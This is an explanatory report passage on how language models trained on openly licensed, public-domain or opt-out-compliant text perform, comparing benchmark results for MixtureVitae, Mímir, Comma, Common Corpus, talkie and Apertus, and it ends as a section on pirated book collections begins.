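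MixtureVitae's high average also depends on two tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where it led FineWeb-Edu by 13 and 28 points. Nezhurina and colleagues found these two tests the most sensitive to instruction-like training text. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu averaged 64% and MixtureVitae 59%. MixtureVitae was also weak on HellaSwag and PIQA, as the Comma mixture had been in the first experiment.

To find which part of the dataset was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens, removing one part at a time. Without the instruction, reasoning and mathematics material, the score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, fell from 47% to 3%. Without the web text, it fell only to 41%. A high score is not surprising, because MixtureVitae contains GSM8K's own practice questions and many similar ones, though the score held up after the team removed test questions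 that overlapped with the training data. MixtureVitae's result is good evidence that a mostly permitted dataset can produce a strong small model. But a developer could add the same sort of instruction, reasoning and mathematics material to a web crawl, so the result is only weak evidence that permitted text is as useful as web text.

Permitted text had a clear advantage in programming. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, Nguyen and colleagues found that models trained on the Comma mixture scored 22% and those trained on MixtureVitae scored 38%, while no web dataset in their comparison exceeded 1% at 300 billion tokens. Open-source programmers routinely attach licences to their work, so code is one of the few kinds of text with a good permitted supply. The makers of web datasets mostly filter code out, and developers usually add it from separate sources, so the advantage would shrink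 in a complete model.

### What happens when developers honour opt-outs

Developers who respect robots.txt give up far less text than those who use only permitted text. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what this costs. They define the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between two models that are the same except that one trained on a full dataset and the other on what remained after the removal of opted-out sites:

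*data compliance gap = score with the full dataset − score with the opt-out-compliant dataset*

A positive gap means that compliance made the model perform worse. For the same dataset, the gap varies with the test, the size of the model and the length of training.

Fan and colleagues measure the effect of excluding opted-out text in two ways. The exact way is to train one model with that text and one without it, both from scratch, which is expensive. The cheaper way is to train a single model on compliant text for most of its run, then copy it and finish training the copies while gradually lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model. During this last stage, one copy is trained on only compliant text, and the others are also trained on some text from opted-out sites. The cheaper method also imitates a developer who trains on freely available text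 first and later obtains access to particular publishers.

They started with FineWeb-Edu and collected each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025. If a site blocked any crawler on their list, which included those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's AI products and Common Crawl, they removed all its pages, including those from older snapshots. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss model family, applied the same rule to web data going back to 2013.

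The filter removed 8% of the tokens. News, science and technology, and health sites lost the most, while personal blogs became a slightly larger share of what remained. Fan and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each from the full and filtered datasets. Across ten benchmarks, the model trained on the full dataset averaged 42.5% and the one trained on the filtered dataset averaged 42.8%.

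The compliant model's lead comes from a chance result on one test, WinoGrande, in which the model works out what a pronoun refers to. Each question has two options, so guessing scores 50%. The full-dataset model scored 52.2% and the compliant one 57.5%. On the other nine tests, the full-dataset model was ahead by about 0.3 points on average, which is also too little to matter. Both models scored 32.0% on MMLU and 42.0% on HellaSwag.

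Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so other FineWeb-Edu pages replaced the removed ones in the compliant model's training data. The experiment therefore measures how much better the opted-out sites are than their replacements, not the effect of having less text, which would become noticeable only if a developer ran out.

#### Removing news, and adding back medicine

Fan and colleagues next simulated every news publisher opting out. They took all the pages of 1,158 publishers out of the compliant dataset, which removed another 4% of the tokens. The average score was 42.6%. Scores also held up on questions about political claims and facts that change over time, where the researchers had expected newspapers to help most.

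They attribute this to news spreading to other sites. They searched both versions of the dataset for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times page. Matches made up 0.354% of the documents in the full dataset and 0.267% in the compliant one, so about three quarters of the matching text remained despite the newspaper's opt-out. Much of it was on blogs and other sites that had republished Times articles, which helps the developer but undermines the opt-out.

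The compliant model did worse, however, on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements that people had written to deceive a model. Fan and colleagues think the loss of newspapers may have caused the second weakness. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) describes a study of opt-outs that found 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

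To measure the effect of particular subjects, the team used the cheaper method and added back opted-out news, medical, or mathematics and science sites. Only the medical sites made a consistent difference. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the copy trained with the medical sites scored 63.0% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, while the copy trained only on compliant text scored 61.4%. On a mix of public health and science claims, the scores were 46.9% and 44.5%.

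These gains are small and uncertain. The medical sites held about ten billion tokens, seven to ten times as many as the news or science sites, so medicine may have stood out because there was more of it. But ten billion tokens is only 0.2% of the 4.5-trillion-token dataset. If the team added the sites in proportion, as they report, the final 100 billion tokens contained only about 0.2 billion from the medical sites, which is surprisingly little to produce a gain of 2.4 points. In the shorter runs of 100 billion tokens, the medical sites did not help on PubMedQA at all. The medical gap may well be real, but the experiment needs to be repeated to confirm it.

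Fan and colleagues' result means that a developer could honour the objections made by January 2025 with almost no loss of general ability. It doesn't show whether a developer could also do without text from people who had not objected. They describe the result as evidence that developers can use "fully open data", which is too generous because text that complies with opt-outs is still mostly unlicensed.

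A robots.txt rule can also exclude openly licensed text. The filter removed StackExchange, for example, whose CC BY-SA text is in the Common Pile. The same may apply to some of the medical loss, since the Common Pile has 3.8 million openly licensed articles from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers. A developer who checked licences as well as robots.txt files would recover some of what the filter removed.

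### Norway's books and newspapers

The English experiments compared public datasets. Norway's Mímir project tested commercially published books and newspapers, which crawlers mostly cannot reach. In November 2023, organisations representing Norwegian rights holders asked the government for payment for the use of their works in AI training. The government told the National Library to measure what those works contribute to a model. The library worked with two universities and had about six months. The rights holders agreed to let the experiments use their works.

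de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, describe 17 models with seven billion parameters each. They built a base dataset of 40 billion words from web crawls, Wikipedia, government reports, code and older books. An extended dataset of 82 billion words included everything in the base set plus 18 billion words from publishers' books and 9 billion from their newspapers. They trained one model on each from scratch, with the same number of tokens.

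They then trained the base model for another 10,000 steps on one selection of publishers' text at a time, such as newspapers only or fiction only. Two more models had a warm start, meaning that the team continued training an existing model, in this case Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from a French company, instead of starting from random parameters. The other four were versions of the main models with extra training on about 5,000 Norwegian instructions.

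The team tested every model on 28 Norwegian-language tasks, grouped the tasks into nine skills, and added up the nine skill scores. The table shows the main results.

| Model | Total score | Change from base |
|---|---|---|
| Base, from scratch | 414.0 | |
| Extended, from scratch | 441.8 | +6.73% |
| Base, then non-fiction books and newspapers | 441.0 | +6.52% |
| Base, then newspapers | 440.4 | +6.37% |
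| Base, then all books | 427.3 | +3.22% |
| Base, then translated books | 409.5 | −1.07% |
| Base, then fiction | 408.2 | −1.40% |
| Base, warm start | 480.3 | +16.0% |
| Extended, warm start | 483.0 | +16.7% |

The 6.73% is a relative gain in the total score across nine skills. It equals 28 points, an average of about three per skill, but sentiment analysis, summarising, and Norwegian grammar and usage account for nine tenths of it. World knowledge rose by 2.3 points, while translation and the score for fairness and truthfulness fell slightly. So publishers' text improved the model's handling of Norwegian more than its knowledge of facts.

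Newspapers alone produced almost the whole gain, and about twice as much as books did, even though the newspaper collection was half the size. Newspapers helped most with grammar and translation. The grammar tests include one on commas and another on correcting mistakes, so carefully edited prose is an obvious advantage.

Training on fiction lowered the total score. Models trained on it produced the most varied text but, among the models trained on publishers' text, had the weakest grammar and punctuation. The National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024) calls this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate known for writing very long sentences. The library admits that it had no good way to assess creative writing and that its tests lean towards commercially useful tasks, so its result does not show that novels are worthless for training. De la Rosa and colleagues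 write that fiction was the only selection that made the model worse, but their table shows that translated books did too.

#### More Norwegian, or better Norwegian?

The extended dataset differed from the base dataset in more than its copyright status. It was twice as large and contained far more Norwegian, so the gain might come from having more distinct Norwegian text and not from the quality of professional writing. The team also kept the balance between languages constant, so adding Norwegian text required adding foreign text and code. About 15 billion of the 42 billion extra words came from web crawls, code, Wikipedia and other sources unrelated to the publishers.

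The equal training budget only partly addresses this. The team estimates that the base model went through its data about three times and the extended model about twice. According to the formula for repeated text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, three passes are worth about 96% as much as the same number of fresh tokens, which suggests that repetition by itself did the base model little harm. But the formula describes how well a model predicts text in general. Repeating an article cannot teach a model a name or an idiom that the article does not contain, so a wider collection could still help.

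The proper control would be a third dataset that adds 27 billion words of other Norwegian text to the base set. The team could hardly have built it, because they had already kept all the Norwegian text that survived cleaning, while discarding much of the Swedish, Danish and English. For a small language, publishers may hold most of the good text that is not yet in a web crawl. If so, a developer who wants to improve a model has little need to separate the effect of more Norwegian text from the effect of using publishers' text, but a government that wants to work out what the writing itself is worth still does.

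The results for separate selections are also uncertain. Those models trained for 10,000 more steps than the base model they are compared with, or about 16% more, and the team lists no control model that spent the extra steps on base text. Some of the gain from newspapers may therefore come from longer training. Longer training does not guarantee improvement, however, since the fiction model trained for just as many extra steps and got worse. The selections also differed in size, and the National Library of Norway notes that training made more than five passes over smaller ones, such as fiction and translated books, and about two over newspapers. The fiction model may have done badly partly because it trained on the same novels too many times.

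For each task, the team used the best result from several wordings of the question and several numbers of worked examples, which favours lucky results and adds some noise to the scores. Because of this, and because the team trained only one model of each type, a difference of one or two per cent between selections is not reliable.

The base dataset also contained a lot of unlicensed text, since two collections of web crawls supplied 28 billion of its 40 billion words. Mímir therefore measured what a developer gains by adding publishers' text to a web crawl, and its results are weak evidence of how a model would perform without the crawl.

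#### The warm-start result

When training started from Mistral, adding publishers' text made almost no difference. The base model scored 480.3 and the extended one 483.0, a gain of 0.6%, and de la Rosa and colleagues do not know whether that gain is statistically significant. Both models did much better than the extended model trained from scratch. Starting from an existing model raised scores more than twice as much as adding books and newspapers did.

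De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. The amount of training may matter more than the quality or licence of the text, and Mistral may already have been trained on so much that adding more brought little benefit. Or Mistral may already have been trained on similar material, which nobody outside the company can check because its developer has not disclosed the training data. The team calls its choice of Mistral a flaw in the design and suggests repeating the experiment with a model whose training data are public.

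If the first of these explanations is right, a developer with enough other text hardly needs rights holders' work. If the second is right, their work may be valuable, but Mistral's developer has already benefited from it without paying. Either way, a warm start does not avoid unlicensed text, because the starting model almost certainly learned from it.

### Why English and Norwegian results differ

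Removing 1,158 news publishers from the training data had almost no effect on an English model, but adding newspapers raised the total score in a Norwegian experiment by more than 6%. These results are compatible because the experiments differed in several ways.

The most important difference is how much other text was available. FineWeb-Edu contains trillions of tokens of English, and an event that one newspaper covers will probably also appear in other newspapers, an encyclopedia and several blogs. Fewer other sources cover a Norwegian event. Fan and colleagues removed 4% of a vast dataset and replaced it with similar pages, whereas the Norwegian team added new text to a dataset that already included the available Norwegian web.

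The tests also measured different skills. An English model trained on 100 billion tokens already writes grammatically, and benchmarks such as MMLU do not test grammar. The Norwegian models were still learning the language, and much of their gain came on tests of grammar and usage. The warm-start result is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Mistral had already learned how languages work from a great deal of English before it was trained on the project's Norwegian text.

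English developers may still need publishers' text. The English opt-out experiment covered only web pages, not commercially published books, which are long, carefully edited and mostly absent from the open web. The Norwegian experiment did not test a model with as much general text as a leading English model would have. Together, the results show only that opt-outs do little harm to a model where substitutes are abundant and that professional text is useful where they are scarce.

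### What small models cannot show

The models in these experiments had between 0.13 billion and 7 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 2 billion. Frontier models are much larger and train on far more text, so the results may not apply to them.

Small models are poor at remembering rare facts. Fan and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions from New York Times articles. Their model trained on the full dataset scored 28.9% and the compliant one 27.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, scored 89.8% without being given the articles. A capable model may be able to guess some of the answers, but the contrast suggests that experiments on small models cannot show much about the value of newspaper facts, because small models fail to learn them even when the newspaper is in the training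 data. Fan and colleagues accept that larger models memorise more readily, and leave open whether the compliance gap grows with model size.

Rankings can also change as models grow. MixtureVitae ranked eighth of nine datasets with the smallest models and fourth with the largest. Most of the other datasets kept their positions, but the gaps between them grew, which is a reason to suspect that permitted text would fall further behind at larger sizes. Longer training may have the opposite effect, since Fan and colleagues found that their compliance gaps in factual knowledge were mostly less prominent after 1.7 trillion tokens than after 100 billion.

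A controlled test with a small training budget makes permitted text look better than it would at scale, because scarcity becomes a problem only in large training runs. A model trained on trillions of tokens would have to be trained on the same sources many times or on less suitable text such as patents.

When the Norwegian team trained its models further on about 5,000 instructions, the advantage of the extended dataset fell from 6.7% to 2.9%. Frontier developers use far more instruction data, and they also train models at length by having them attempt tasks and learn from their successes. This later training might make up for weaknesses in the pretraining text, or those weaknesses might limit what it can achieve. Multiple-choice tests on freshly pretrained models cannot show which is the case.

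The experiments have stayed small because training is expensive. Each Norwegian model that the team trained from scratch took 50,000 hours of graphics processor time to train on about 260 billion tokens. At the same rate, training a model of that size on Qwen 3's 36 trillion tokens would take roughly seven million hours, and a fair comparison needs at least two such models. The companies that could most easily afford this also have the most to lose if the results show that they could have done without unlicensed text.

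## Complete models trained on permitted or opt-out-compliant text

Several teams have trained complete models under data restrictions, some on trillions of tokens. The results are harder to interpret than those of the controlled experiments, but some of the runs are long enough for the limited supply of permitted text to matter. Comma is the most direct test of permitted text, and Apertus, a Swiss model family, is a much larger test of opt-out-compliant text.

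### Comma: seven billion parameters and permitted text only

Kandpal and colleagues trained two Comma v0.1 models with seven billion parameters each, Comma-1T on one trillion tokens and Comma-2T on two trillion. Both closely follow the architecture of Meta's Llama models. The team also trained a new tokenizer on permitted text, so that no part of the process depended on unlicensed material.

Research papers made up about a third of the training tokens. StackExchange and code made up 13% each, openly licensed web pages and Wikimedia sites such as Wikipedia 9% each, and GitHub discussions 6%. Patents were the largest source after cleaning but made up only 4% of the training tokens. News from about 20 outlets that publish under open licences made up 0.04%.

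For about the last 38 billion tokens, the team switched to better sources, leaving out patents, court opinions and old books, and gradually lowered the learning rate. The final model is an average of the parameters of ten versions saved during this stage. Comma-2T repeated the same mixture, with up to 16 passes over some sources.

Kandpal and colleagues compared each model with seven-billion-parameter models trained on the same number of tokens, but from unlicensed text. They also included Alibaba's Qwen3 8B as a reference for current practice. The average covers eleven tests: the seven from the earlier experiment, with ARC split into its easy and hard sets, plus BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and two sets of Python exercises, MBPP and HumanEval. A model gets credit for a Python exercise if any of ten attempts works. Scores are percentages.

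| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Average of 11 | MMLU | ARC (hard) | HellaSwag | PIQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma-1T | 1 | 54.7 | 42.4 | 52.8 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 36.5 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 | 54.5 | 40.3 | 44.5 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| MPT | 1 | 54.3 | 30.2 | 46.5 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 27.3 |
| StableLM | 1 | 54.0 | 45.2 | 50.8 | 75.6 | 77.0 | 23.1 |
| Llama 1 | 1 | 53.4 | 34.8 | 44.5 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 19.9 |
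| RedPajama-INCITE | 1 | 48.6 | 27.8 | 42.8 | 70.3 | 76.0 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 | 58.8 | 48.5 | 49.5 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 43.1 |
| Comma-2T | 2 | 57.4 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 55.8 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 26.1 |
| OLMo Twin | 2 | 51.6 | 28.2 | 45.2 | 73.4 | 77.9 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 71.3 | 77.0 | 57.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 94.5 |

Comma-1T has the highest average in its group, but it leads the next three models by less than a point. Kandpal and colleagues write that it beats the matched models on over half of the tests, but their full results show it ahead of all five models on only five of the eleven tests, because StableLM did better on MMLU. Two of those five are the programming tests, where Comma benefits from a training mixture that is almost a fifth code and GitHub discussion. Without the programming tests, Comma-1T averages 58.9%, while Llama 1, MPT,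 OpenLLaMA and StableLM all average between 59.7% and 59.9%.

Differences this small mean little. The team trained the one-trillion-token model twice more with changes to the recipe, and those runs averaged 53.5% and 53.8%, compared with 53.6% for the main run before the team averaged its saved versions. Averaging the versions added about a point, which is more than Comma-1T's lead over OpenLLaMA, MPT or StableLM. Scores on individual tests varied much more between the three runs. They ranged from 45.2% to 50.8% on the hard ARC questions, and this variation probably explains why Comma-2T did worse there than Comma-1T despite twice the training.

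Comma's weakness in everyday knowledge is too large and consistent to be noise. All eight matched models beat the Comma model in their group on HellaSwag, PIQA and OpenBookQA, and their lead on HellaSwag was 8 to 15 points. Doubling the length of training raised Comma's HellaSwag score by only 1.8 points. The smaller controlled experiments had found the same weakness, so it very likely comes from the kind of text rather than from model size or training length.

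Repeating training text did less harm than one might expect. Comma-2T scored 2.7 points higher than Comma-1T on average and 7.4 points higher on MMLU, although it trained on no new documents. The average gain is about the same as the 2.4 points between Llama 1 and Llama 2, whose developer could add new text.

The models Comma matched date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since become much better at filtering web text. The controlled experiments with FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu suggest that a model trained on a modern web dataset would be harder to match. Comma therefore shows that permitted text can produce a seven-billion-parameter model about as good as the early Llama models. This refutes the claim that a useful model is impossible without unlicensed text, but it does not show whether permitted text can match the best web data at this size.

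### The Common Corpus models

Langlais and colleagues trained two smaller models on Common Corpus, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The 350-million-parameter model trained on the filtered subset of about a trillion tokens, which took 2,944 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. The 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on the whole corpus and then three times on the filtered subset, roughly five trillion tokens in all, which took 23,040 processor-hours.

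The team reports that the models perform comparably to models trained on closed or unlicensed data. They base this on three multilingual tests with two options per question, so guessing scores 50%. The model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one in MultiBLiMP, choose the right ending to a short story in XStoryCloze, and choose the likely cause or effect of an event in XCOPA.

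| Model | Parameters | MultiBLiMP | XStoryCloze | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus model | 350 million | 77.4 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 76.2 | 53.3 | 54.4 |
| XGLM | 564 million | 71.1 | 53.7 | 55.0 |
| BLOOM | 560 million | 68.3 | 53.2 | 54.1 |
| Common Corpus model | 1.2 billion | 79.7 | 52.6 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 79.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| XGLM | 1.7 billion | 71.0 | 56.9 | 57.4 |
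| OLMo | 1 billion | 69.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 |

The grammar results are good, and the 350-million-parameter model beats XGLM and OLMo models several times its size. On the other two tests, it comes last in its group, and it barely beats guessing on story endings. The larger model beats only OLMo on these tests, and OLMo was trained mainly on English. "Comparable" is therefore a fair description of the grammar results but a generous one for the other two tests. None of the three tests measures factual knowledge or programming.

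More training would probably not have helped much, since the larger model was trained on over 4,000 tokens per parameter, about 200 times the usual rule of thumb. The weak scores on stories and causes fit the pattern of the Comma models, because old newspapers and government documents contain little about ordinary life today. Another possible reason is that such a small model has to divide its capacity among many languages.

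### Talkie, a model of the world before 1931

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one of the larger recent models trained on permitted text, which they built under a more extreme restriction. The model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, which is in the public domain in the United States. They wanted to study how a model without modern knowledge behaves, not to avoid unlicensed text. But they also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb with the same architecture and amount of computing, so the pair is the closest thing to a controlled experiment at this size.

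Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but clearly worse on knowledge. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from the choice of subjects in old publications and from scanning software errors.

Talkie's developers measured the effect of scanning errors separately. Models trained on text from conventional scanning software achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same works with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Because much permitted text is old print, better transcription could make the existing supply of public domain text considerably more useful for other models too.

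In April 2026 the team estimated that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, and that this would be enough to train a model similar in ability to the original ChatGPT. For the chat version of talkie, the team used Anthropic's Claude models to judge its answers and to produce practice conversations, so that version does not rely on permitted text alone.

### Certification of models trained on permitted text

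Customers usually cannot check what a company trained its model on. Fairly Trained addresses this by certifying generative AI models. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all training data to be provided under a contract with a rights holder, carry a suitable open licence, be in the public domain worldwide, or belong to the developer. Applicants must also show that they check their sources and keep records of the data. Fairly Trained announced at the launch that developers relying on fair use cannot get the certificate.

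The rules also apply to any third-party model that a developer builds on or uses to write synthetic training data. Developers therefore can't start training from the weights of a typical open-weight model. The rules would almost certainly exclude the chat version of talkie too, because it was trained on conversations that Claude wrote.

The certification fee depends on annual revenue. A company with revenue under $100,000 pays $150 to apply and then $500 a year, while one with revenue over $10 million pays $500 to apply and then $6,000 a year. Even for a very small developer, certification is cheap compared with training a model, and the hard part is getting the data.

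Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* identifies KL3M, from the legal technology company 273 Ventures, as the first certified language model. It shares its name with the KL3M dataset. VentureBeat's *The first Fairly Trained AI large language model is here* lists US government documents and old legal filings among the model's sources. Many of the other certified products generate music, a field where a few companies own large catalogues and can license them in one agreement.

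The certificate guarantees where the data came from but doesn't measure the model's ability. Even the guarantee is hard to apply in some cases. A book published in 1928 is in the public domain in the United States, but it may still be protected in countries where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death. A strict reading of "worldwide" could exclude some of the old printed text in Comma's training data, although Comma meets the spirit of the rules better than almost any other model of its size.

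### Apertus: opt-outs honoured, licences mostly absent

Apertus comes from the Swiss AI Initiative, a collaboration between two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The first version, released in September 2025, has models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English.

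The web text used to train Apertus complies with opt-outs but is not licensed. The team filtered the million English and million non-English sites that had contributed the most text to FineWeb and its multilingual successor, using the retroactive robots.txt filter that Fan and colleagues had tested. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. When a site's robots.txt file was unavailable, the team treated the site's text as usable.

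The *Apertus* technical report refers in places to "permissively-licensed data", which is accurate for the code in the training data but not for most of the web pages. Apertus therefore provides evidence about what developers lose by honouring opt-outs, but hardly any about training on permitted text.

The team also used a method called Goldfish loss to stop the models from reciting their training text. Training skips the correction for about 2% of tokens, so the model never learns a long passage without gaps. To test this, the team planted passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times each. The models were no better at continuing these passages than ones they had never seen, with 22 exceptions among 10,672. All 22 were from canonical works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which also appear on the web in slightly different copies that defeat the method.

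#### How the first version scored

After pretraining, the 8-billion-parameter model was about level with open-weight models of its size. It scored 61.6% on MMLU, against 63.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 71.9% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Across seven tests of factual knowledge, several of them about regional culture, it averaged 3.7 points more than Llama. The 70-billion-parameter model did worse against models of its size, scoring 65.2% on MMLU against 75.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and 83.3% for Qwen2.5 72B. However, it had the highest score of all 16 pretrained models in the comparison on XCOPA, the multilingual test of causes and effects.

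The next table compares the models' chat versions, with scores in percentages. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options, and MATH contains competition math problems. The cultural score averages five tests, one of which is about Switzerland, that measure local knowledge in many languages. OLMo 2 and SmolLM3 are fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face, respectively.

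| Model | Fully open | MMLU | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval | Cultural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Yes | 69.6 | 30.6 | 30.8 | 73.0 | 61.5 |
| Apertus 8B | Yes | 60.9 | 27.0 | 18.2 | 67.0 | 58.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Yes | 77.9 | 35.0 | 44.3 | 69.0 | 58.1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Yes | 61.7 | 34.2 | 51.8 | 89.7 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 87.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 95.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No | 86.6 | 46.9 | 67.8 | 95.4 | 66.8 |
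| Qwen3 32B | No | 83.7 | 56.5 | 69.2 | 97.0 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 79.1 | 42.6 | 66.8 | 95.6 | 60.7 |

Apertus was competitive on tasks where its many languages helped but weak on almost all others. It led the fully open models on cultural knowledge, and its 70-billion-parameter version was better than Llama 3.3 at translating between German and all six written forms of Romansh, a Swiss minority language. On graduate-level science, it scored less than six points above guessing, while Llama's score was nearly twice as high.

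#### Apertus 1.5

The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the team made it by continuing to pretrain the existing models, with four trillion more tokens for the smaller and two trillion for the larger. The new versions accept images and sound, can work through a problem before answering, and can handle four times as much text at once. Public AI, which hosts the models internationally, expects Apertus 2 "in months, not years".

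The team released Apertus without benchmark scores, promising them in a technical report in the following weeks. Practical use gives some indication of quality. The Canton of Ticino runs its internal translation service on Apertus to keep sensitive documents away from commercial providers, and a Basel newsroom uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reported more than four million downloads in the first year and judged that the model was closing the gap with its rivals but still weak on key tasks.

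### Why these models trail

The remaining gap could come from differences in the text, the amount of training, post-training, or the quality of the engineering. Comparing one restricted model with one leading model combines all of these effects, but comparing pairs of models that differ in fewer ways can partly separate them.

The best comparison is with a model that differs only in its training data, and among these models only talkie has such a counterpart. Comma's matched models are an imperfect substitute because their developers used other recipes. They suggest that training on permitted text did little harm overall but left a real gap in Comma's everyday knowledge. Nobody has trained a version of Apertus on the unfiltered data. In small experiments, Fan and colleagues found almost no loss from removing the same share of English text, so the opt-outs probably don't explain much of Apertus'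 deficit.

**Amount of training.** Qwen3 8B averaged 13.9 points more than Comma-2T and 12.5 points more than DeepSeekLLM, the best of the models trained on two trillion tokens of unlicensed text. If Comma-2T had matched DeepSeekLLM, about nine tenths of its gap with Qwen3 would remain. Most of that remainder probably comes from Qwen3's better methods and 18 times longer training, but this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

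For a developer limited to permitted text, the supply of data partly limits the amount of training, since a run as long as Qwen3's would take almost 80 passes through the cleaned Common Pile. Comma-2T gained from a second pass through its mixture, but there is no evidence that a tenth pass would help as much.

**Later training.** Apertus' low scores in mathematics and programming probably have little to do with its web text. SmolLM3 has less than a twentieth as many parameters as the larger Apertus model, but it scored 21 points higher on MATH and 17 points higher on HumanEval. *Apertus* notes that most of the rival models, unlike Apertus, had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the ones it solves. Its knowledge gap has a different cause, because the 70-billion-parameter model already trailed Llama by 11 points on MMLU before any later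 training.

**Engineering.** The two Apertus models learned from nearly the same text, but on MMLU the smaller one is close to Llama 3.1 8B while the larger one is far behind Llama 3.1 70B. If the text were the main problem, the smaller model would probably lag too. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Apertus' average on the factual tests by 2 points and Llama's by 13.5. A shorter training run doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3 was also trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

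The Swiss team says it lacked time to work out how the learning rate should change with model size, which is a plausible reason for a large model to learn too little. Another possible explanation is a weakness in the text that might become visible only at 70 billion parameters, since Nezhurina and colleagues found that differences between datasets grow with model size. Training both sizes again on the same text with a better-tuned recipe would show which explanation is right, but it would be expensive.

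The comparison also depends on language, because about 40% of Apertus's training text was in languages other than English, which lowers its scores on English tests. OLMo 2, a mainly English model with less than half as many parameters, beat the larger pretrained Apertus by 6.7 points on the English MMLU. It trailed the same Apertus model by 0.8 points on a multilingual version of MMLU and by 6.4 points on INCLUDE, which tests regional knowledge in 44 languages.

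### How far the frontier is

Both teams tested Qwen3 8B, so its scores can be used to compare the two families. It scored 77.0% on MMLU in the Comma comparison and 79.1% in the Apertus one, which suggests that the two ways of testing are similar enough for a rough ranking. Comma-2T scored 27 points lower than Qwen3 8B, and the conversational Apertus 70B scored 9.5 points lower despite having almost nine times as many parameters. By this measure, in 2025 the best model trained on opt-out-compliant text was behind a small open-weight model, and the best model trained on permitted text was further behind.

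Frontier models in late 2026 are well beyond that marker. MMLU understates the gap because leading models score close to its maximum, so GPQA is more informative. On GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, Apertus 70B scored 31% and the best open-weight model in the same comparison scored 60%. Open-weight models have also become much larger since then. Willison (2026) gives 2.4 trillion parameters for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, 34 and 40 times as many as Apertus 70B.

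The gap is much smaller in simple practical work. *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*, by the Swiss digital agency Liip, compares answers from Apertus 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 20 questions. GPT-5.6 Luna won six, Apertus won two, and 12 were ties. When the first version of Apertus was compared with an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model won nine to three, with eight ties. Twenty questions are very few, and ties are common when both models can handle a task, so the test shows that Apertus 1.5 is adequate for this kind of question, but not that it has nearly caught up.

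Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Swiss project, told CSCS that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models" but about transparent AI that organisations can build on. Its supporters have good reason to judge it by what a canton or a newsroom needs. But neither family of models gives much reassurance to a developer who wants a frontier model. Both were trained with far less computing than the leading companies use, so they have not shown whether permitted or opt-out-compliant text is enough at the largest scale.

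## Evidence from books: what models remember and what lawsuits revealed

Comma trained on scans of old books, and Apertus mostly on web pages. Neither had a large supply of modern books, which are nearly always under copyright. Some of the leading developers took such books from pirated collections. As a result, there is better evidence on the value of books than on that of any other unlicensed text. Researchers can test which books a model knows, authors' lawsuits have exposed what developers wrote about books in private, and a court settlement has put a price on each book.

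Most of the pirated copies came from shadow libraries, websites that offer books and articles for free download regardless of copyright. The best known is Library Genesis, or LibGen, which scientists in Russia started around 2008. By January 2025 it held more than 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers, according to The Atlantic's *The Unbelievable Scale of AI's Pirated-Books Problem* (2025). Books3 is much smaller, with about 196,000 books. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, took them from another shadow library, Bibliotik, and converted them to plain text so that anyone could train on the kind of material OpenAI had presumably used for GPT-3. Books3 became part of the Pile, and Meta trained its first Llama models on it. Websites have since removed Books3 because of copyright complaints.

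### The name cloze test

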